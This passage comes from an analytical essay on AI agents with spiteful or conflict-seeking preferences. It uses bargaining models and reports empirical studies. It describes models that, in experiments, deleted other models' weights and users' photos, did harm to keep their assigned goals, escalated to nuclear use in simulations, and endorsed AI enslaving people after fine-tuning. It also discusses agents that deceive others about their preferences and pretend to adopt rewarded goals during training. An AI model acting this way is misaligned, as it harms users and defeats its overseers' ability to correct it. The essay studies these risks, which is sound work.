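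The exception is an agent that puts no value on its own share, which is what Clifton means by pure spite. It wants only to minimise B's payoff, so it gains nothing from a division that leaves B as well off as war. Klumpp and Mialon (*On Hatred*, 2013) use a different scale, on which a player divides a total weight of 1 between its own payoff and its rival's loss. They show that two players' interests are exactly opposed when the weights they put on each other's losses add up to 1, which is the same condition as a product of 1 in the table. On their scale, a completely hateful player facing a selfish one also meets this condition.

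Moderate spite can cause wars by making other problems worse. With both spite weights at 0.5, the bargaining range is 0.067 wide, a third of its width between selfish sides. Suppose that striking first instead of second adds 0.1 to a side's chance of winning. Selfish sides would still have stable divisions, but spiteful sides would have none because 0.1 is more than the width of their range, so neither could trust the other not to attack. Spite also makes incompatible demands more likely, because it leaves fewer divisions on which the two sides' demands could agree.

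Spite also gets a side better terms. If B makes the offers, a selfish A gets 0.5 and an A with a spite weight of 1 gets 0.6. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds the same trade-off in a model where a side's attitude to conflict can differ from the effect of conflict on its resources. Sides that are tougher than their resources justify get better bargains but also get into more wasteful conflicts.

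### Valuing the fight or a single settlement

The model can include an agent that enjoys fighting by subtracting the value it places on the fight from its costs. Suppose both sides are selfish, and A values the fight at 0.15 but bears only 0.1 in costs. A gains 0.05 from war and B loses 0.1, so together they lose 0.05. Any division that gives A between 0.65 and 0.7 is better than war for both. This range disappears when the total value the two sides place on fighting reaches their total costs, which here are 0.2. A settlement can exist even if one side gains from fighting, as long as the other side loses more and can compensate it.

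The two effects combine. If A values the fight at only 0.05 and both sides have a spite weight of 0.5, the width of the range is 0.15 × 0.75/2.25 = 0.05. This assumes that B also dislikes A's enjoyment of the fight.

Two AI systems that value only the fight could fight a simulated war instead, with no real damage. Whether this works depends on what they value about fighting, since a simulation would not satisfy an agent that wants real danger. Spiteful agents lack the option of substituting a simulated war.

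An unforgiving agent behaves like one that has bound itself to a demand, except that it never chose to. If A will accept nothing below 0.65 and B nothing below 0.45, they fight. The safeguards for incompatible demands don't help them. Programs that renegotiate, for example, replace a fight with an outcome both sides prefer, and no such outcome exists here. If only A is unforgiving, an ordinary B can concede 0.65 and still do better than in a war.

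Sides may fight out of spite, to punish, or because they value conflict itself, without any strategic reason. In Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace*, motives such as vengeance or ethnic tension lead some combatants to make inflexible demands. If a rival cannot tell these combatants from others, a flexible side can gain by imitating them. Inspection would expose the imitation, but it would not make truly inflexible combatants more willing to compromise.

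### What inspection can still do

Inspection prevents war over spite when a peaceful division exists but one side doesn't know what the other will accept. Suppose A is selfish and makes an offer that B can only accept or refuse, and B is either selfish or has a spite weight of 1. A selfish B accepts a share of 0.3, while a spiteful B demands 0.4. If A offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is selfish and expects 0.5 from war when B is spiteful. A does better with the low offer whenever the chance that B is spiteful is below one half, but that offer leads to war whenever B is spiteful. If A could read B's goals, it would offer 0.3 to a selfish B and 0.4 to a spiteful one, and both would accept. Disclosure therefore solves the problem when the private information is about spite, as it does when it is about strength.

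Inspection can also show that no bargain exists. If A and B each find that the other has a spite weight above 1, they can stop negotiating, but each also learns that the other will probably attack. The side that gains more by striking first may do so at once. The two might have stayed at peace longer if each had thought the other was selfish.

Other parties can use the same knowledge to protect themselves by refusing to sell weapons to a spiteful agent, keeping out of its reach, or joining forces to deter it. But a spiteful agent is harder to deter than a selfish one. Suppose A can raid B for a gain of 0.1, and B loses 0.2. A fine just above 0.1 deters a selfish A. If A's spite weight is 0.5, the raid is worth 0.2 to it, so the fine must exceed 0.2. At a weight of 4, the fine must exceed 0.9.

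Klumpp and Mialon show that compensating the victim can work better than fining the attacker. If A's spite weight is 4 and an outside party promises B 0.225 after any raid, A no longer gains by raiding, because its dislike of B's compensation cancels out everything it enjoys about the raid. The more A hates B, the closer the necessary compensation gets to the damage itself. At a spite weight of 0.5, the compensation would have to be 0.4, so a fine is cheaper when spite is mild. B can get a similar effect by making itself easy to repair, for example by keeping backups that a raid cannot reach. Neither measure deters A unless A believes in it, so inspection has to work in both directions.

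Neutral rules for allocating a contested item may also fail when agents are spiteful. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) studies agents that may try to lower their rivals' payoffs, depending on how well they themselves are doing. It looks for rules that every agent would willingly take part in, that give no agent a reason to lie about what the item is worth to it, and that spite cannot disrupt. If the rules must also treat all agents alike, or may give the item only to the agent that values it most, the only rules that qualify never allocate the item. Agents that could read each other's valuations would not need rules that induce honest reports, so the result does not directly apply to them.

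Readable goals have a drawback for agents that are not spiteful. Macé and colleagues want developers to reduce spite, but they consider the objection that an AI system that seems less spiteful will get worse offers. In the model, A's minimum falls from 0.57 to 0.5 when its spite weight falls from 0.5 to 0. They expect this loss to be small, partly because other agents may know little about what determines the system's preferences. I find this reason weak when agents can read each other's goals. Their other reason, that rivals may have made their commitments without considering how spiteful the system is, could still hold.

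### Trading a preference away

An AI system that can alter its own code might agree to give up a preference as part of a bargain. Macé and colleagues note that agents generally try to preserve their preferences, because they judge a proposed change by their current goals. A spiteful agent therefore has no reason to give up its spite for nothing, but it may do so in exchange for a better outcome.

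In the earlier first-strike example, A would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first, 0.55 if B attacked first, and 0.6 if both attacked together. If both have a spite weight of 0.5, no division is stable. If both dropped their spite, every division giving A between 0.55 and 0.65 would be stable. By its present, spiteful goals, A values a division that gives it 0.6 at 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and a war that both start together at 0.35. B values the same division at 0.1 and the war at 0.05. Both therefore prefer changing their goals and settling to fighting that war.

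Only one of them needs to change, so they may disagree about which one. If only B drops its spite, the stable divisions give A between about 0.62 and 0.65. If only A drops its spite, A gets between 0.55 and 0.58. Each would prefer that the other change, just as each wanted the other to accept in the insist-or-accept game. They can avoid this dispute if each changes only if the other does.

Changing an agent's goals is useful mainly where an ordinary promise would have many loopholes. An agent that still wants to harm its rival may keep looking for ways to do so that its promise not to attack does not forbid, and changing its goals removes that motive. But the rival must be able to check that the change is real and lasting. If the owner could restore the old system, this is as hard as checking any other commitment.

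A spiteful agent may also have a material reason to refuse to give up its spite. Klumpp and Mialon analyse a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and effort costs one side more than the other. Suppose it costs the weaker side twice as much. If neither side is spiteful, the stronger side's expected material payoff is 0.444. If only the stronger side is spiteful, with a spite weight of 0.25, it fights harder, the weaker side puts in less effort, and the stronger side's payoff rises to 0.459. If only the weaker side has that spite weight, its own payoff falls from 0.111 to 0.089 because its rival fights harder in response. The weaker side would therefore gain by giving up its spite even without payment, while the stronger side would want to be paid to give up its own.

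The two agents could also build a joint successor that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. If each has a spite weight of 0.5 and their goals count equally, each agent's spite offsets only half of the other's self-interest. The successor then values each unit that either side gets at 0.25, so it would try to benefit both. If both spite weights are 2, it values each unit at −0.5 and would try to leave both sides with as little as possible. There is a weighting that makes the successor value gains to both sides only if the product of the spite weights is below 1, which is also the condition for a bargaining range.

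When the product is exactly 1, every change that one side likes is one the other dislikes, so they have nothing to trade. When it is above 1, both sides would welcome a change only if it left both materially worse off. These agents' preferences most need changing, but the agents would therefore never agree to change them.

### War that is not a failure of bargaining

Fearon's claim that war is inefficient in hindsight has an exception for states that enjoy fighting "as a consumption good". The theory also does not cover a war between two agents whose spite weights multiply to 1 or more. No agreement exists that both would prefer to the war, so it is not a costly conflict.

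The same applies to some wars that only one side wants, as in the earlier example where A's enjoyment of fighting was worth 0.25 to it. B loses a great deal from such a war, but no concession it would be willing to make is enough for A to prefer peace. Clifton describes such conflict as not costly for at least one agent, and treats this as equivalent to there being no outcome that all parties prefer to it. These conditions differ when A values the fight at only 0.15. A then gains from fighting on balance, but B can still offer a concession that leaves both better off than war, so if they fight anyway it is a costly conflict.

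Other scholars treat such motives as central to explaining war. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow compiled a data set of wars since 1648 and found that rising, great and dominant powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material interest. He concludes that the evidence does not support rationalist theories of war. But what states fought for does not explain why they failed to settle, which is Fearon's puzzle. If a state wanted recognition as a leading power, its rivals could have granted it without a war. Lebow's finding is a stronger objection if standing came from winning battles, because then no rival could have conceded it peacefully.

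Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, makes the related complaint that scholars have relied on assumptions about leaders' preferences without showing that these hold universally. *Data and Five Reasons for War* summarises Blattman's list of five ways in which the bargaining model can break down, which includes "intangible incentives" as well as uncertainty and commitment problems. This broader list seems more useful to me for predicting wars, but Fearon's separation is better for choosing a remedy, because more disclosure or stronger promises cannot produce a settlement that neither side wants.

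Clifton thinks agents are quite unlikely to have preferences so extreme that they lose nothing by fighting, and places such preferences at the far end of a spectrum. Milder versions narrow the bargaining range, but the ordinary remedies can still protect it. A war between agents with the most extreme preferences may harm people who are not fighting, including those who built the systems. These people are not party to a bargain between two agents that both want the war, so they would have to prevent it by other means, such as keeping weapons out of the agents' control or changing the agents' goals before the dispute begins.

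## How AI systems could acquire such preferences, and what tests find

### Spite in evolution

Biologists call an act spiteful if it lowers the reproductive success of both the animal that does it and its victim. Natural selection should usually eliminate such behaviour. Watson and colleagues describe the main exception, in which an animal can spread its genes by harming a stranger less related to it than the average member of the population, if the harm benefits the animal's relatives. Known examples are extremely rare.

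Selection can also favor harming others when an animal has few rivals, because it depends on how well the animal does relative to them. Suppose an act lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and its victim's by *h*, in a population of *N*. The average fitness of the others falls by *h*/(*N* − 1), so the actor gains on them if *h* is more than *N* − 1. The harm has to exceed 4 in a group of five and 999 in a population of 1,000. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, credit Schaffer with showing in 1988 that finite populations allow spite to evolve.

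Watson and colleagues list other possible origins of spite. It may deter aggressors, it may do well in small groups where spiteful individuals mostly meet others who aren't spiteful, or it may be a by-product of punishing people who don't cooperate. According to Macé and colleagues, few people have a general wish to seriously harm others regardless of what those others have done, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. Hostility to outsiders lies between the two and seems to have played a large part in genocides.

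Macé and colleagues think training could make an AI system spiteful by rewarding it for beating others, teaching it to imitate vengeful people, leading it to generalise badly from something harmless, or favouring spite because rivals give in to it.

### Rewards for beating others

If developers keep only the highest-scoring agent, lowering the other agents' scores improves an agent's chance of being kept. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld makes the same point about tournaments between programs.

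Suppose four agents all play each other, and in any match an agent can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of its opponent's points. The table shows their final scores.

| Agent | No harm | Only A harms B | Every agent harms every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 29 | 12 |
| B | 32 | 27 | 14 |
| C | 28 | 28 | 10 |
| D | 25 | 25 | 7 |

If the developers reward agents for points, A loses 1 point by harming B. If they keep only the winner, the same act makes them keep A instead of B. Once all four agents behave this way, the ranking is the same as without any harm, but each agent has 18 fewer points. A still has a reason to continue, because if it alone stopped, it would tie with C on 15 points instead of finishing ahead.

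The incentive is strongest when there are few competitors. With only two, one side's loss is always the other's gain, but with many, hurting a particular opponent is unlikely to improve one's own rank unless a few leading contenders can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players can't hurt an opponent without a substantial loss to themselves. He also notes that rankings encourage gambling, because a small chance of first place can be worth more than a reliably good score. Training on rankings could therefore make systems risk-seeking as well as spiteful.

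An agent trained like this might harm others only when its rank depends on it or, more dangerously, it might learn the simpler goal of making its opponents lose, which earned just as much reward during training. Macé and colleagues describe a similar problem with punishment. If agents cooperate because each would punish a defector forever, nobody defects and the punishment never happens. Training then doesn't discourage excessive punishment, and an agent may later use it on a rival that breaks an agreement by mistake.

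This argument is theoretical, and Macé and colleagues say its importance depends on how often developers train agents in such environments or select them by relative performance.

### Human examples and narrow training

A model trained to imitate people can pick up their vengefulness. If the examples come from someone who often retaliates without benefiting, a desire for revenge is a simple way for the model to reproduce that behavior. Macé and colleagues also mention that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. A model that copied this mistake would behave somewhat like a spiteful one without wishing anybody harm.

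Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. On questions unrelated to code, the new model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent malice of the examples, not from the code itself. The experiment does not show that the model would give anything up to hurt a rival, because it gave up nothing by answering with hostility.

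Researchers can detect some of these traits in a model's internal activity. In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared a model's activity when its instructions told it to be evil with its activity when they told it not to be, and used the average difference to define a direction. Shifting the model's activity in this direction made its answers more malicious, and further training that made a model malicious also shifted its activity that way. A rival with access to the weights could take the same measurement, but might miss an agent's hostility towards certain opponents unless the test included one of them.

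In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers pushed a model along a direction they associate with pain and compared its choices with those it made under no push and under a push in a random direction. The table shows how often the model chose each action. The alternative was to do nothing, except for the last two actions, where it was to decline the request and to give the accurate answer, respectively.

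| Action | No push | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete another model's weights | 0% | 21% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights | 5% | 21% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Carry out a harmful request | 9% | 41% | 60% |
| Send a false answer | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A state inside a model can therefore make it much more destructive, although a random disturbance accounts for part of the change. The model was even more likely to delete itself than to delete another model, so this looks like general destructiveness rather than a wish to harm others.

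### When rivals can see a taste for punishment

The remaining route depends on transparency. In the bargaining model, a side with a visible spite weight gets better terms, so an agent or its designer may want one. To study whether such preferences would spread, economists assume that preferences determine behavior and that agents with higher material payoffs become more common. AI systems with higher payoffs could become more common because developers keep and copy the versions that do best.

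*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example that resembles two boats fishing in the same lake. A boat that makes an effort of *x* while the other makes an effort of *y* earns (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². Two selfish boats each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose one boat has a spite weight of 0.5, meaning that it maximizes its own earnings minus half the other's, and both boats know this. The spiteful boat fishes harder, at 4.52, and the selfish one cuts its effort to 3.87 because there is less left to catch. The spiteful boat earns 16.02 and the selfish one earns 14.98. When spiteful boats are rare, selfish boats are mostly paired with each other and earn 16, so the spiteful boats earn slightly more and their numbers grow.

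Two boats with a spite weight of 0.5 earn only 14.81 each when they meet, so more spite is not always better. Alger's formula gives a stable spite weight of 0.2 in this example. At that weight, every boat earns about 15.6, less than when all were selfish.

Which preferences help an agent depends on the kind of game. Spite that others can see helps when more effort by one side makes the other side's effort less worthwhile, as in fishing. Macé and colleagues extend this to games like Chicken, which the insist-or-accept game resembles. Visible altruism helps when each side's effort makes the other's more valuable, as in teamwork. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, selfish agents prevail, because a hidden preference cannot make a rival back down.

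Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allow any preference over outcomes, not just different degrees of spite. They reach the more hopeful conclusion that when agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Suppose all the boats have a spite weight of 0.2 and make an effort of 4.17. A new type of boat could make the same effort when it met them, but only 3.33 when it met its own kind. It would earn 15.6 with the old boats, as they do with each other, and 16.7 with its own kind, so it would spread.

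This depends on the old boats treating the new ones as they treat each other. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, drop that assumption and let an agent's preferences depend on the type of agent it faces. The old boats could then fish at an effort of 20 whenever they met a boat of another type, leaving the other boat nothing to earn. An old boat would lose 200 each time, but such meetings are rare while there are few newcomers. As long as newcomers make up less than about a fifteenth of the population, the old boats earn more on average and the newcomers die out.

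Herold and Kuzmics prove that, if agents nearly always see each other's types, this kind of preference can stabilise any outcome in which agents treat each other alike and get more than they could secure alone, even a wasteful outcome. The result holds in every two-player game of the kind they study, and no other preference can displace this one. They note that this resembles the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, in which a commitment device punishes anyone who submits a different device.

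AI systems could be especially well placed to single out outsiders for hostility. Herold and Kuzmics note that an agent sometimes needs to know only that its opponent is not of its own type, and a program can check this by comparing files. Transparency therefore tends to eliminate indiscriminate spite when it is wasteful, but it can protect spite towards agents of other types.

How well agents can see each other also matters. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents can give up some payoff to become sophisticated enough to deceive others about their preferences. Even when they give up little, essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. But an efficient outcome lasts only if the gain from breaking it is less than the payoff given up for the extra sophistication, divided by the probability that the deception works. In the treaty example, breaking the agreement gains 0.2. If the extra sophistication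 reduces an agent's payoff by 0.05 and the deception works half the time, the ratio is 0.1, which is less than the gain, so the agreement does not last. If the deception works one time in five, the ratio is 0.25 and the agreement survives.

Dekel and colleagues found that some outcomes may stop being stable if agents can see each other's preferences perfectly, even if only rarely. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this does not happen when the agents' observations are almost uninformative, however frequent they are. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the theory to agents from separate populations, a setting closer to that of AI systems from different developers. It also finds that efficiency can matter whenever agents have some chance of seeing each other's preferences.

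Agents that can choose their partners could avoid a spiteful one instead of punishing it. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) compares selfish agents with agents that want to maximise the total payoff. The agents that maximise the total prevail if the efficient outcomes give both partners equal payoffs, and lose out otherwise. Partner choice is more relevant to trade than to war, because an agent cannot choose who attacks it.

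These models usually assume a very large population whose members meet at random. A few developers with a few powerful systems would be closer to the group of five animals, where harming a rival more easily benefits the attacker. A developer can also design a vengeful system without waiting for one to evolve.

### Punishment in economic games

Several research teams have tested language models with games that psychologists use to measure costly punishment in people. In a third-party punishment game, an observer sees someone divide money unfairly with another person and can pay to punish the divider. The observer is not a victim and will never meet the divider again, so a selfish observer would do nothing.

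*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents built from four language models with 1,159 people. A divider had 30 points to share. An observer with 10 points could punish the divider by reducing its earnings to nothing, which meant giving up between 0 and 9 points, depending on the round. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for agents running on DeepSeek-R1.

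People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as punishing took more of their own points. The models did not punish equal splits, but they punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10, and the number of points it took affected them less. Liu and colleagues report that the models tended to punish even when the unfairness was slight and punishing took many points. An observer that gives up 9 points to destroy 16 belonging to someone who kept one point more than an equal share acts as if it had a spite weight above 0.56 towards that person.

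The way the researchers asked may explain part of this. In the main comparison, every participant rated their feelings before deciding. In a second study, the researchers left this question out for some participants and found that answering it made punishment more likely. The effect was larger in three of the models than in people, though not in o3-mini. The models are also old. The two that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, so later reasoning models might behave more like people. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also uses games in which the victim can punish, and measures the smallest offer a model will accept. A victim's refusal is harder to interpret, because it may express a demand for a fair share as well as a wish to punish.

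### How much choices in games show about preferences

A model may also recognise a well-known experiment and reproduce how it usually goes. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 model on a ten-round game in which four players can contribute to a shared pot. People gradually contribute less in this game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and the models still contributed in the last round even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that the models recall a fixed way of playing for each type of game instead of working out what to do in the particular game.

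Teo's paper is a working draft by one researcher about one family of models. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models did collapse to defection in the last round. Cooperation varied 48-fold between models, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Instructions can also change a model's apparent preferences. Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how much people care about others, and *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) notes that it correlates with how much they cooperate. It can be written as an angle, which is negative for people who would give up some of their own payoff to make others worse off. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned such angles to language models in a game where players share the upkeep of a port. A player with an angle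 of −15°, which corresponds to a spite weight of about 0.27, used cards that harmed the port 60% of the time when it had the chance, compared with 20% for a player with an angle of 60°. The first player averaged 10 points and the second 4.

The models were following the researchers' instructions, so these choices show the models' capabilities rather than their preferences. The difference may not matter much to a rival, since an operator could give a deployed system the same instructions.

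Simulated crises are equally hard to interpret. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published simulations in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in almost all of the 21 games, and no model surrendered or fully gave way. The models may value winning for its own sake, expect their opponents to back down, or be playing leaders as novels and histories portray them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could offer a model a settlement that was clearly better for its side than fighting, and assure it that the other side would keep to it. A model that still refused would show something like an unforgiving preference.

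Another test is to present the same choice in different ways. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) pairs goals with harms, so that a model can keep its goal only by doing the harm. It presents each pair in several forms, from a few lines of text to a simulated inbox. The model answers with a single word or symbol, in free text, or by using software tools. Doing the harm in every form would be much better evidence of a preference than doing it only in the inbox. The same method could test for spite by letting the model harm its rival only if it also accepts a loss itself.

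### Removing the incentive to be spiteful

Oesterheld's remedy for tournaments is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own group. In the earlier tournament, A might be in a group with C and play only B and D. If A then gave up a point to harm B, it would only lower its own score relative to C's.

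This makes the results less precise, because each entrant meets fewer opponents (20 instead of 39 with 40 entrants). An outsider could also bring back the incentive by running all the published programs against each other, or by declaring whichever group winner has more points the real champion. Organisers could publish only the rankings, but then nobody would know how close the scores were, and entrants would have more reason to gamble on coming first.

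Macé and colleagues propose similar changes to training. Developers could judge agents by their absolute scores, reward them for benefiting others, and replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also remove games like Chicken, filter vengeful examples out of the human data, and search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it. Some of these changes conflict with other safety work. For example, one proposed way to supervise AI systems has two of them compete to win a debate in front of a judge.

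Macé and colleagues are not confident that these measures would work on a system whose training had otherwise failed to give it the goals its developers intended. A system might pick up rough motivations early in training that later become its goals. Developers would then have to predict both which motivations a training method produces and what goals they turn into. Alternatively, early training might matter little, and the goals might depend on what the training rewards and which solutions neural networks tend to find. Changing the rewards would then help only if the system adopted the rewarded goals instead of pretending to until training ended.

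The main objection is that a system also needs to be willing to punish. Suppose A can raid B for a gain of 0.1, and B can retaliate, losing 0.05 itself and making A lose 0.15. A selfish B won't retaliate, because that would only add to its losses, so A raids it. If B has a spite weight above 1/3, A's loss from retaliation outweighs B's own, so B would retaliate. A can see this and doesn't raid.

B could deter A equally well without spite by using a binding program that retaliates exactly once after a raid. A spiteful B has no reason to stop, because every further retaliation is as attractive to it as the first. This matters if A raids by accident, or if B wrongly believes that A raided. Agents that can read each other's commitments therefore have little need for vengeful preferences, but for an agent that cannot bind itself, such preferences may be the only thing that makes its threats believable.

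Macé and colleagues accept that AI systems should sometimes punish others, but say that developers still need reliable tests to tell useful punishment from spite. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm, partly because spite could also weaken deterrence by making AI systems with human values less willing to ally against those without them.
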